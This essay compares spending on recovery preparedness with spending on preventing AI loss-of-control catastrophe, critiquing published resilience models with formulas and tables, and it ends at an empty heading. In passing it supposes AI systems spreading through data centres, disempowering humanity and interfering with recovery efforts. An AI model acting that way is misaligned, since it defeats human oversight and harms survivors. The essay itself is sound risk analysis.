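# Cost-effectiveness of recovery preparedness compared with preventing AI catastrophe

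## What is being compared and how it is measured

Prevention and recovery preparedness are two ways of spending money to address the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. Prevention is spending that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Most of it goes to alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules for building and releasing such systems. Recovery preparedness is spending before a catastrophe that raises the chance of rebuilding afterward. A foundation or government with another billion dollars to spend must choose one or split the money between them.

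Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argues for prevention on the grounds that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues for resilience measures because they are politically feasible and can start at once, whereas a slowdown of AI development or a solution to alignment may never arrive. These claims are compatible, since Krueger's applies to catastrophes that leave nobody alive, and how easily a project can start has no bearing on how much good it would do. To weigh the two claims, a funder needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is to leave people able to rebuild, how much preparation would help those people, and what the rebuilt world would be worth.

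### Terms

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. It can be partial or total.

A partial loss of control does catastrophic damage but leaves survivors with a real chance of regaining control and rebuilding. For example, governments might cut the electricity supply to stop AI systems that have spread through the world's data centres. The shutdown could work but cause a famine, because farming and transport would fail without power. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) mentions a deliberate blackout of this kind among the ways the world could lose its electricity.

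After a total loss of control, no human action can restore human self-government, whether or not people survive. Extinction is one example. Another would be a world in which AI systems keep everyone well fed but run industry and the armed forces and accept no human veto.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides the same range of outcomes into three degrees. Deviation covers harm too small to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that would be hard but not impossible to contain, and strict loss of control covers anything beyond that. The bounded and strict degrees correspond only roughly to partial and total, because containing an event is different from rebuilding after it.

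An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but have no lasting say over civilisation's direction. Extinction by AI and permanent disempowerment are both total losses of control. A partial loss of control becomes irreversible collapse when recovery fails.

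Spending on prevention includes, for example, a test that catches a deceptive AI model before its release. Resilience is the capacity of a society to keep functioning through a shock and recover from it. A second factory for an essential medicine adds to resilience in ordinary years as well as in disasters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, treat societal resilience as a part of AI risk management, alongside technical safeguards. Recovery preparedness is the part of resilience that concerns rebuilding. One example is a store of unplugged shortwave radios, with printed instructions for farming without machines. Another is a refuge, a place designed to survive a global catastrophe and help the recovery that follows, such as a staffed settlement on a remote island with seeds, tools and a technical library.

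### The unit

A basis point is 0.01 percentage points. Spending achieves one basis point per billion dollars if each billion lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by that amount, say from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. The measure is absolute, so a billion dollars that removed one hundredth of a 10 percent risk would score ten basis points, while the same proportional cut to a 1 percent risk would score one. The figure should refer to the risk over the whole future, because a danger that people avert this century may come back in the next.

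Recovery preparedness is hard to measure in basis points of extinction risk. A refuge improves what happens after a disaster without making the disaster less likely, and the world that recovers may still be worse than the one that was lost. It can be included by measuring the value of the long-term future instead of survival alone. If that future is worth 1 without a catastrophe and 0 after extinction, one basis point is a gain of 0.0001 in its expected value. Reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points produces this gain, and so does raising the future's value from 0.2 to 0.7 in a scenario that has a 0.02 percent chance of happening.

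Denkenberger and colleagues express their results as the gain in far-future potential per dollar. A gain of 10⁻¹³ per dollar equals 10⁻⁴, or one basis point, per billion dollars.

### The next dollar and the average dollar

Average cost-effectiveness is total benefit divided by total spending. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the benefit from the next dollar spent, which is what a funder with an extra billion dollars needs to know. The two can differ greatly because people entering a field tend to do the cheap and useful things first.

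The common way to get from one to the other is to assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. If X is the money already spent, the total benefit is

k × ln(X) + a constant,

and the value of the next dollar is k / X, where k sets the scale. The next dollar's value thus falls in proportion to what people have already spent. Once a field has absorbed 30 billion dollars, the next dollar does a tenth of what it did at 3 billion. (A whole billion is large enough to blur this slightly. Going from 3 to 4 billion buys a little under nine times as much as going from 30 to 31.)

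Marginal and average cost-effectiveness differ widely for small programmes. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that less than $100,000 had been spent on their preparations for a loss of industry, and they consider a programme of $30 million. If returns are logarithmic, the first new dollar achieves about 50 times the programme's average and the last dollar about a sixth of it. One could quote any of these figures as the programme's cost-effectiveness, so comparing the first dollar for one cause with the average dollar for another is of very little use.

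Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for the Future of Humanity Institute, called this pattern the law of logarithmic returns and argued that it should hold roughly in any field with many different one-off problems. He points to the United States, where the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed about level while research budgets have grown exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them multiplied. Logarithmic returns would produce both trends, although Cotton-Barratt concedes that other causes may be at work in the case of drugs.

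The law is an approximation, and he expects it to underestimate returns when a field is new and overestimate them when the field is near its end. A study he cites, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. With square-root returns, spending ten times as much would reduce the value of the next dollar to about a third of what it was, compared with a tenth under logarithmic returns.

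This matters here because preparation for AI catastrophes is a much younger field than alignment research. The expression k / X grows without limit as X approaches zero, so a cause on which nobody has yet spent anything will appear more cost-effective than every established cause, even if its projects are poor. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guide to how fast a field's value declines as spending rises, but they don't show that the field had much value to begin with, which depends on k.

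The curve also has a problem at the upper end. In *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor to the resilience models explains that they assumed logarithmic returns only for roughly the first $3 billion of AI safety spending and the first few hundred million dollars of resilience spending. The $30 billion example extends the curve to about ten times the AI safety limit.

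*Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but has modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell with a flatter curve, on which the next dollar's value is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375. If spending rose tenfold, the next dollar would keep about 42 percent of its earlier value on the flatter curve, compared with 10 percent on the logarithmic one. This difference, a factor of about four, is modest next to the rest of the uncertainty. In the model of Denkenberger and colleagues, the high and low estimates of what a marginal dollar spent on AI safety achieves differ by a factor of 600.

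### The formula

The comparison needs seven quantities besides the probability of an AI catastrophe.

- p is the probability of an AI catastrophe, whether partial or total.
- q, the recoverable share, is the fraction of AI catastrophes that are partial.
- s is the chance that a refuge survives a partial catastrophe.
- d, the decisive chance, is the chance that a surviving refuge turns a failed recovery into a successful one. If survivors elsewhere would have rebuilt anyway, the refuge decides nothing, so d can never exceed the chance that recovery would fail without it.
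- v is the worth of the long-term future after a successful recovery, as a fraction of its worth without a catastrophe.
- u is the same fraction after a failed recovery.
- R is the average value of the future after a partial catastrophe, before any new refuge exists. If recovery succeeds with chance c, then R = c × v + (1 − c) × u.
- f is the fraction of the AI catastrophe risk that a given amount of prevention removes.

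Start with the loss that a catastrophe causes. If it is total, the future drops from 1 to 0. (Counting every total loss of control as 0 is a simplification, since people might live tolerable lives under AI rule.) If it is partial, the future drops from 1 to R. Averaged over both, a catastrophe leaves q × R of the future's value and destroys 1 − qR. Before anyone spends the billion, the expected value of the future is therefore

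1 − p × (1 − qR).

Prevention that removes a fraction f of the risk gains

p × f × (1 − qR).

Preparedness leaves p alone and raises R. A refuge does so by s × d × (v − u), the chance that it survives and proves decisive times the difference that a successful recovery makes. Its gain is

p × q × s × d × (v − u).

Dividing either gain by its cost in billions of dollars and multiplying by 10,000 gives basis points per billion dollars. The quantities s, d and f all depend on what the money buys, so for a marginal comparison they should be estimated for the next billion dollars spent. The formula also covers preparations other than refuges, such as a radio network or a food plan, if s is the chance that the preparation still works after the catastrophe.

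A refuge helps only if the catastrophe happens, the catastrophe is partial, the refuge survives it, the survivors outside are failing, and the refuge changes that. Each probability in the product is conditional on the ones before it, so s is the chance of surviving a partial AI catastrophe, which could be quite unlike the chance of surviving a nuclear war. One very small factor makes the whole product small. If q is zero, preparedness gains nothing and Krueger is right, but if q is merely low, his conclusion depends on the other numbers.

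Mild catastrophes do not help the case for refuges much either, because a disaster from which survivors would recover unaided adds to q but not to d. Refuges help most in catastrophes of intermediate severity. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, finds a similar pattern for individuals. Preparation does little in the worst scenarios and most in a "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but the right supplies or plans still help.

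Prevention has a shorter chain, but the expression for it contains an assumption about which catastrophes the money prevents. It supposes that prevention removes the same fraction of partial and total ones. If it removes a fraction f₁ of the total catastrophes and f₂ of the partial ones, the gain becomes

p × [f₁ × (1 − q) + f₂ × q × (1 − R)].

When f₁ and f₂ are equal, this reduces to the earlier expression. The difference between them matters because preventing a total catastrophe saves the whole future, while preventing a partial one saves only 1 − R of it. Safeguards that mostly prevent recoverable catastrophes would therefore be less valuable than the earlier expression implies. They would also leave a larger share of the remaining catastrophes unrecoverable. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the chance of recovery, given a catastrophe, can fall even while total existential risk goes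 down.

They use a similar formula, in which existential risk is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe times (1 − Q), plus the probability of reaching a permanent endpoint without such a catastrophe, for instance by gradual disempowerment. Q is the chance of avoiding every existential endpoint once the catastrophe has happened, so it includes successful recovery, whereas q covers only the opportunity to recover. If a recovered future is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and existential endpoints can be reached only through a catastrophe, then qR equals Q and the two formulas agree. In the formula used here, gradual disempowerment that amounts to a total loss of control is included in p and lowers q.

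### Why the probability of catastrophe cancels

Both gains contain p. Dividing the gain from preparedness by the gain from prevention removes it:

q × s × d × (v − u) / [f × (1 − qR)].

Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent and 50 percent should therefore agree on how to divide a billion dollars between recovery preparedness and prevention, if they agree on everything else in the ratio. A higher probability makes both kinds of spending look better compared with malaria nets or asteroid detection, and it may justify a larger total budget, but it doesn't by itself favour one over the other.

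The proviso matters because beliefs about p tend to come with beliefs about the other quantities. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely because alignment is very hard will expect a billion dollars of research to remove only a small fraction of the risk, which lowers f and helps the case for preparedness. Someone who thinks it is likely because advanced AI would overpower any human resistance will have a lower estimate of q, which hurts the case. The comparison also depends on f being a fraction. If a billion dollars of prevention removed a fixed number of basis points regardless of the size of the risk, the gain from prevention would stay the same as p rose, while the gain from preparedness would grow.

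The cancellation fails altogether when the two kinds of spending address different dangers. Stored food and radios would be useful after a nuclear war, and that benefit does not grow with p. The more of a refuge's value comes from its use in non-AI disasters, the more a high estimate of AI risk favours prevention.

In the published models that compare resilience with AI safety, all of the benefit of resilience comes from hazards other than AI. Denkenberger and colleagues consider a loss of electricity and industry, and *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* considers agricultural catastrophes such as nuclear winter. Each model uses one probability for its own hazard and another for an AI catastrophe, so the probabilities do not cancel in the comparison. Neither model estimates how far preparation would help the survivors of an AI catastrophe, so neither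 contains q, or s and d for that case. A funder can use these models to judge whether preparing for a blackout or a failed harvest is a better use of money than AI safety, but not to judge the value of preparing for the aftermath of a loss of control.

A brief search in October 2026 found no later study that estimates the cost-effectiveness of recovery preparedness relative to prevention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, so it covers only prevention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* directly addresses recovery after a loss of control, but it argues for investing in resilience on the grounds that this is politically feasible and would deter AI systems from attempting a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki have the right structure for the comparison but choose not to put numbers in it.

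## Two published models that compare resilience with AI safety

In 2021 and 2022, David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce published two models that compare resilience with AI safety research. Denkenberger and Tieman worked at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They chose AI safety because many people who study existential risk consider AI the greatest such risk. If preparing for other disasters did more good per dollar, that would be a strong reason to give it money that might otherwise go to AI safety.

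The industry model, by Denkenberger and colleagues, covers events that would cut off electricity across the world or a large region, such as an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, or the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. About $5 million of the $30 million programme would buy a radio network with ten transmitters that can reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers that can print instructions. About 80 percent of the world's population would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor vehicles. The rest of the money would pay for writing and testing the instructions (how to make hand tools for farming, treat water, or hitch a car to a large animal) and for planning where governments would move people.

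The foods model, in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, covers failures of agriculture. The worst of these is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for five to ten years. Most factories and power stations would still work in such a disaster. The programme it evaluates consists of planning, research and development for foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

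Each model also includes a milder catastrophe, in which the world loses about 10 percent of its industry or its food.

### How the models work

For each catastrophe, the models estimate the gain from preparing by multiplying four numbers: the catastrophe's yearly probability, the number of years the preparations would stay useful, the share of the long-term future's value that the catastrophe would destroy, and the share of that loss that the preparations would prevent. They then divide the gain by the cost of the preparations to get the gain per dollar.

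In Sandberg's inputs for foods, a nuclear war has a probability of 0.5 percent a year, which adds up to about 37 percent over 75 years. If the war would destroy 7 percent of the future's value, the expected loss is about 2.6 percent. Preparations that prevent a fifth of this loss gain about 0.5 percent of the future's value, or 50 basis points, for $40 million.

Nobody knows any of these inputs well, so the authors gave each one a range instead of a single value. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times to produce a distribution of results. Most of the ranges are lognormal, so a value ten times the median is as likely as a value a tenth of it. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median because high draws raise the mean more than low draws reduce it.

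Each model has two sets of inputs. Denkenberger prepared one with the help of a poll or survey, and Sandberg supplied the other. These are the means:

| Input | Industry, poll | Industry, Sandberg | Foods, survey | Foods, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 25 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Global catastrophe: yearly probability | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
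| Global catastrophe: long-term value lost | 16% | 7% | 42% | 7% |
| Global catastrophe: share of loss prevented | 40% | 3% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 percent catastrophe: yearly probability | 3% | 0.4% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 10 percent catastrophe: long-term value lost | 13% | 0.03% | 13% | 0.03% |
| 10 percent catastrophe: share of loss prevented | 12% | 5% | 30% | 30% |

(The text of the industry paper puts Sandberg's mean for the value lost in a 10 percent catastrophe at 0.4 percent. The range in the paper's list of inputs implies about 0.03 percent, which is also the figure in the foods paper.)

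The survey version of the foods model uses a published estimate of the chance that Russia or the United States launches a nuclear war because it wrongly believes it is under attack, lowered to account for 47 years in which this did not happen. Sandberg started with almost no assumptions and based his estimate on 77 years without a nuclear war. Both versions leave out any war with China, and the survey version also leaves out deliberate attacks, so the probabilities are probably too low.

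Both models allow for moral hazard, the possibility that a backup plan makes people less careful. For nuclear war, the authors reason that a food plan should have little effect on how many weapons governments keep, because the discovery of nuclear winter made the expected death toll about ten times higher but reduced the damage that the arsenals could do by only about 10 percent. They deduct 4 percent of the benefit in the survey version and 0.4 percent in Sandberg's.

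### Where the inputs came from

The poll took place at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018. After a presentation on the subject, audience members chose one of four ranges for how much of the long-term future a global loss of industry would destroy. Half of the respondents chose the highest range, 10 to 100 percent, and the authors recorded each of those answers as 30 percent. They also asked how large the loss would be if someone spent $30 million on preparation. The 40 percent in the table comes from comparing the two sets of answers.

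For resilient foods, ALLFED surveyed 32 researchers who study global catastrophic risk, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. The paper acknowledges that such respondents are likely to overestimate both the harm of nuclear war and the value of resilient foods, and that the questions assumed some benefit by asking what percentage of the harm $100 million would prevent. It defends the survey because it adds views other than the authors' own, but eight replies add very few.

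The two sets of inputs differ most on the milder catastrophes. The survey respondents thought, on average, that a sudden 10 percent shortfall of food would destroy 13 percent of the value of humanity's long-term future. Sandberg's mean is about 400 times lower. One of the survey's examples of such a shortfall was a volcanic eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, which did no obvious damage to humanity's long-term prospects. A modern shortfall could be worse, particularly if it led to a nuclear war, but 13 percent is hard to believe as an average. This estimate greatly affects the result, because with the survey's inputs these shortfalls contribute about as much to the value of resilient foods as full-scale nuclear war does.

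The survey's inputs are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. Multiplying their means implies that nuclear war and food shortfalls together destroy nearly 13 percent of the future's value in 20 years, but the AI part of the model puts existential risk from all sources at 16 percent over 100 years. An expected loss of value is not quite the same as a probability of existential catastrophe, but the two should be of similar size, and at the survey's rate the loss from these agricultural disasters alone would reach 16 percent in about 25 years. Sandberg's inputs for foods imply a loss of 2.6 percent over 75 years, which does not conflict with the AI part of the model, so his results deserve more weight than the survey's.

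Another question is whether so little money could prevent so much harm. In the survey version, spending about $80 million removes 30 percent of the long-term damage from a nuclear war. By comparison, the international network of research centres behind much of the green revolution in farming received $7.1 billion over 30 years. The authors reply that companies are already developing several of the foods. They therefore consider it fairer to compare the spending with one of those centres, which costs $20 million to $50 million a year, or with a pilot plant for a new chemical process, which costs $1 million to $20 million.

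These are reasonable figures for the cost of the research, but the 30 percent depends on governments using the research in the months after a nuclear war, and the figures are not evidence that they would. There is little agreement on this point. In the industry model, the poll implied that $30 million would prevent 40 percent of the damage from a global loss of industry, while Sandberg expected $50 million to prevent 3 percent.

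### The AI safety submodel

Both papers estimate the value of AI safety research with the same method. They adapted it from the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model of donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and from work by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. Their changes roughly doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI safety. The version in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* has four steps.

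1. **The risk.** Total existential risk over the next 100 years has a mean of 16 percent, and AI's share of it has a mean of 26 percent, which together give about 4 percent. A direct estimate of the AI risk gives 8 percent. The authors put two-thirds of the weight on the two-part calculation, because it forces more thought, and one-third on the direct estimate. The result is about 5.4 percent. This is the risk that remains after all the safety work they expect to happen anyway.

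2. **The effect of one more researcher.** About 500 people work on safety by the time dangerous systems exist. Doubling their work would avert another 3 percent of the bad outcomes, so the average added researcher averts 3% / 500, or 0.006 percent. With logarithmic returns, the first researcher added does about 1.4 times as much as the average (1 / ln 2 = 1.44).

3. **The effect on the size of the field.** Each person who joins now leads others to join, and the total increase averages 2.3 people. The model does not charge for the salaries of the others, which favours AI safety, as the authors point out.

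4. **The cost.** A researcher costs $6 million over a whole career.

If we multiply the means, one new researcher removes about 0.02 percent of a 5.4 percent risk. That is about a tenth of a basis point for $6 million, or 18 basis points per billion dollars. This estimate is for the next dollar spent after the world has spent $3 billion on AI safety, the same amount that 500 careers would cost at $6 million each.

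The simulation gives a very wide range around this figure, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.2 and 100 basis points per billion dollars in the foods paper, and 0.08 and 50 in the industry paper. Much of the uncertainty comes from the 3 percent in the second step, which itself ranges from 0.1 to 10 percent. That estimate is a judgement about how hard the alignment problem is, which nobody has a way to measure.

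### Results

The authors compare AI safety with the first, average and last dollar spent on the resilience programme. Each number in the table below is the mean gain per dollar from resilience divided by that from AI safety. The percentage, which the authors call their confidence, is the share of simulation runs in which resilience had the higher gain per dollar.

| Inputs | First dollar | Average dollar | Last dollar |
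|---|---|---|---|
| Foods, survey | 400 (98%) | 20 (92%) | 6 (84%) |
| Foods, Sandberg | 100 (99%) | 10 (97%) | 3 to 4 (93%) |
| Industry, poll | 5,000 (over 99%) | 100 (95%) | 20 (88%) |
| Industry, Sandberg | 20 (99%) | 0.2 (76%) | 0.05 (about 50%) |

For foods, the last dollar is the 100 millionth. For industry, it is the 30 millionth with the poll's inputs and the 50 millionth with Sandberg's. The confidence figures for foods match the abstract of the journal version of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. The preprint's abstract gives 86 and 95 percent for the last dollar, but these figures differ from those in its results.

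The ratios for the first dollar are very large mostly because so little had been spent on resilience, less than $1 million even for foods. The last dollar matters more for a funder with a large budget. For that dollar, resilience is more cost-effective than AI safety on three of the four sets of inputs, but 20 times less cost-effective on Sandberg's inputs for industry.

The authors describe their conclusion as robust. They moved the resilience inputs to their pessimistic ends (the 5th or 95th percentile) until AI safety came out ahead. For foods, this took three changes at once in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. For industry, it took seven in the poll version and four in Sandberg's. But they tested only the first dollar, where resilience started with a 20- to 5,000-fold advantage, and they didn't change the AI inputs. The results for the last dollar are much easier to reverse.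 If doubling the work on AI safety averted 10 percent of bad outcomes instead of 3, and each new researcher added five people to the field instead of 2.3, AI safety would be about seven times as valuable. That is enough to beat the last dollar on foods with either set of inputs, and both values are at the 95th percentile of the authors' ranges.

The model's structure affects the results as much as its inputs do. In an earlier version, a catastrophe could harm the long-term future only if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* describes a revision that added other routes to long-term harm, such as a totalitarian government that makes later catastrophes more likely, or worse values built into an AGI. After this and several smaller changes, resilient foods performed about ten times better relative to AI safety than before.

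In a draft of the industry paper that they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denkenberger and colleagues write that AI safety is more important overall than resilience and should receive more money in total. They argue that resilience, as a small and neglected field, should receive its first tens of millions of dollars.

### Why the confidence and the ratio disagree

With Sandberg's inputs for industry, the average dollar spent on resilience is more cost-effective than spending on AI safety in 76 percent of the runs, but its mean gain is a fifth as large. Both can be true because the 76 percent reflects only how often resilience comes out ahead, while the means also depend on the size of the gains.

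Suppose one project always produces 2 units of benefit, while another produces 1 unit in 95 cases out of 100 and 1,000 units in the other five. The first does better 95 percent of the time, but the second produces about 51 units on average. A funder who wants to do the most good in expectation should choose the second.

AI safety is the riskier investment. In the industry paper, the 95th percentile of its estimated cost-effectiveness is 600 times the 5th, compared with 80 times for Sandberg's estimate of industrial preparation. Preparation does better in a typical run, but in a small number of runs AI safety research is so effective that it raises the mean.

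Denkenberger and colleagues consider the confidence figures more reliable because the ratios of means are very sensitive to the spread of the distributions. They are right about the sensitivity, but a funder who relied on the confidence figures would be ignoring the size of the gains, which is most of what matters in decisions about rare catastrophes.

The means are also a problem, because fewer than one run in twenty appears to account for most of the mean for AI safety. If Sandberg's results for industry follow a lognormal distribution, their mean is about 2 × 10⁻¹² per dollar. This is a fifth of the mean for AI safety, which must therefore be about 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, or 100 basis points per billion. That is twice the 95th percentile for AI safety and more than five times the 18 basis points from multiplying the mean inputs. The foods results show the same pattern, with a mean for AI safety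 of roughly 200 basis points per billion.

A likely cause is the distribution used for the number of safety researchers, which the model divides by. The foods paper uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a 5th percentile of 90 and a 95th percentile of 1,000. About 2 percent of that curve lies below zero, and some more lies just above it. Unless the software cuts the curve off well above zero, some runs will assume a field of only a few people, which makes each additional researcher extremely valuable. More people than that already worked on AI safety when the models came out, so those runs describe a situation that could no longer arise.

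Without them, the ratios would shift toward resilience. If AI safety gained 18 basis points per billion, Sandberg's programme for industry would be about as cost-effective as AI safety on average, but the last dollar spent on it would still be about a fifth as cost-effective. So on his inputs, the ratio of 0.05 probably makes industrial preparation look worse than it should, while the 50 percent confidence makes it look better.

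### AI catastrophes in the models are final

The models give no value to recovery after an AI catastrophe because they assume that humanity would not recover. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* defines an AGI catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, and gives the expected outcome as extinction or some other irrecoverable loss. This definition excludes a partial loss of control from which people recover.

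The 5.4 percent risk is therefore the risk of either a total loss of control or a partial one in which recovery fails. Recovery preparedness could make some of those failed recoveries succeed. The models leave out this gain, which is p × q × s × d × (v − u) in the previous section's formula. The industry paper also doesn't estimate how likely people are to shut off the power to stop a rogue AI.

The models' own numbers, such as the 20 or 30 percent of damage that preparations are supposed to prevent in a nuclear war, can't be used to estimate the value of recovery after a partial loss of control of AI. They describe disasters, such as solar storms, that do not act against the recovery effort. An AI system that is still running might search for the radio transmitters or interfere with the food plan. The percentages for foods also assume that most industry keeps working, which might not be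 true if people had switched off the power to stop the AI. Leaving out recovery makes resilience look less valuable than it is, but the models give no means of estimating by how much.

The paper also treats the two hazards as independent, as if a nuclear winter and an AI catastrophe happened in "two separate universes", although one would affect the other. It acknowledges that a nuclear war could prevent anyone from developing AGI, and that AGI would make stored food plans useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing technology that can cope with a failed harvest. This second point is hard to reconcile with Sandberg's figure of 75 years of usefulness unless AGI is a long way off.

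### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, chose the foods paper for its first evaluation. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* introduces the three reviewers, who agreed to be named. They include Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist.

One criticism in the evaluations of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* is that the paper has no "do nothing" option. It compares resilient foods with AI safety, which can show which is better but not whether either is worth the money. This matters mainly to funders who could save the money for later or give it to another cause, rather than to those who have already decided to spend a billion dollars on one of the two.

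*Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) puts the absolute gain from resilient foods at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar. It equates this with 500 basis points per billion dollars and compares it with what Open Philanthropy expects from its last dollar. The conversion is wrong, because a billion times 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ is 0.2, which is 20 percentage points or 2,000 basis points.

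Spending a billion dollars on resilient foods could not gain 2,000 basis points, though, because that is more than the total harm from agricultural catastrophes in the models. These catastrophes reduce the expected value of the future by about 260 basis points on Sandberg's inputs and about 1,300 on the survey's much higher inputs. The figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ describes a programme of some tens of millions of dollars, and multiplying it by a billion assumes that the last dollar would do as much as the early ones.

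Logarithmic returns give a more sensible answer. On Sandberg's inputs, going from $1 million to $40 million of total spending gains about 50 basis points. Continuing along the same curve to a billion dollars would bring the total to about 100. (Even this extends the curve beyond the few hundred million dollars for which the authors assumed it.)

The figure for AI safety needs much less correction because the field starts from $3 billion. If the figure is 18 basis points per billion, another billion would gain about 15 basis points after the correction. Resilient foods would then be six or seven times better, whereas dividing 2,000 by 18 gives a factor of more than 100. If the figure is instead the simulated mean of about 200 basis points, the billion for AI safety would gain more than 150, which is more than resilient foods would gain.

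An economist might also question the discount rate. The model follows the longtermist view that value in the distant future should count almost as much as value today. At a conventional rate of a few percent a year, everything beyond the next century or two would count for very little, which would probably favour resilience. If only the next few generations count, a nuclear winter that kills most people is nearly as bad as extinction, whereas Sandberg's inputs make it only 7 percent as bad. The paper cites an estimate that five years without sunlight would kill about 90 percent of those who survived the war itself. Discounting would also favour preparations that could help at any time over AI safety work whose benefits the model spreads over a century.

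The paper does include some results for the present generation alone. It estimates that saving a life costs between $16 and $12,000 through AI safety, and between $0.20 and $400 through preparing for 10 percent food shortfalls. For comparison, it cites $900 to $7,000 for global health programmes. These figures partly address the complaint about the missing "do nothing" option, since they compare both causes with a familiar alternative. The AI range relies on the same submodel, with the same uncertain 3 percent.

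### Denkenberger's reassessment in 2026

In a 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denkenberger argued that the cost-effectiveness of resilience relative to AI safety had not changed much since 2021. He accepted that the first-dollar results were out of date, because ALLFED had since spent more money. But the papers had also considered the whole resilience effort, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars, and had still found it more cost-effective than AI safety.

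This is true of three of the four sets of inputs, and the published calculations stop at $100 million. With logarithmic returns, the 300 millionth dollar spent on foods would do a third as much good as the 100 millionth. The advantage over AI safety would then fall from 6 times to 2 times with the survey's inputs, and from between 3 and 4 times to just over 1 with Sandberg's.

Denkenberger thinks the comparison still holds mainly because the world will spend far more on AI safety than the $3 billion in the models, particularly if one counts the stock options of safety researchers at AI companies. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would then achieve much less. But logarithmic returns apply to the amount of work done, and stock options may raise researchers' pay without adding any work. If a philanthropist can still hire people at ordinary salaries, higher pay at AI companies would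 not much reduce what the philanthropist's money can achieve.

He also believes that the war in Ukraine and progress in AI have raised the yearly risks of nuclear war and of an engineered pandemic. But he grants that AGI now seems closer, so these risks may matter for fewer years. If AGI arrived in ten years and ended the danger of nuclear winter, Sandberg's 75 years of benefit would shrink to ten. The value of resilient foods would then fall by a factor of about five, even with his model's higher probability of war in the near future. The last dollar would do more good if spent on AI safety, unless the value of AI safety had fallen by a similar amount. The survey version would lose less because it assumed only 20 years of benefit.

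The overall comparison may have changed little, but only if several large changes cancel out. Denkenberger did not calculate whether they do.

As a check, he compared the papers with a newer estimate of AI safety's cost-effectiveness, which put the cost of reducing existential risk by one in a million at $1.2 million. He considered this in good agreement with the papers' median of $2.5 million. The newer estimate equals a risk reduction of about 8 basis points per billion dollars, and the median equals 4. If extra spending had made AI safety much less cost-effective since 2021, we would expect the newer estimate to show less risk reduction per dollar than the old one, but it shows twice as much. The agreement supports the old figure for AI safety but weakens his main argument.

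He also cited an outside estimate for resilient food by Marie Buhl of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She considered a project costing $10 million to $100 million that would demonstrate how to increase food production quickly in a nuclear winter, and estimated its cost-effectiveness at about $260 million per basis point. This is a little under 4 basis points per billion dollars, about the same as the papers' median for AI safety and half the newer estimate. Buhl called her figure extremely rough, and her 70 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 450 basis points per billion dollars. Denkenberger thinks ALLFED can do better with cheaper pilot projects, such as growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions.

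## What alignment and governance spending is estimated to buy

Economists who study AI risk mostly ask how much society should be willing to pay to reduce it. A funder choosing between prevention and recovery preparedness instead needs to know how much risk the next dollar removes. A town might be willing to pay $100 million to eliminate a 1 percent chance that its dam will burst, but spending that much wouldn't necessarily make the dam safe. The repair might cost $1 million, or nobody might know how to do it.

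A government can use willingness to pay to judge whether a project is worth its cost, but a funder can't use it to choose between two projects, because a basis point of risk is worth the same whichever project removes it.

### What society should be willing to pay

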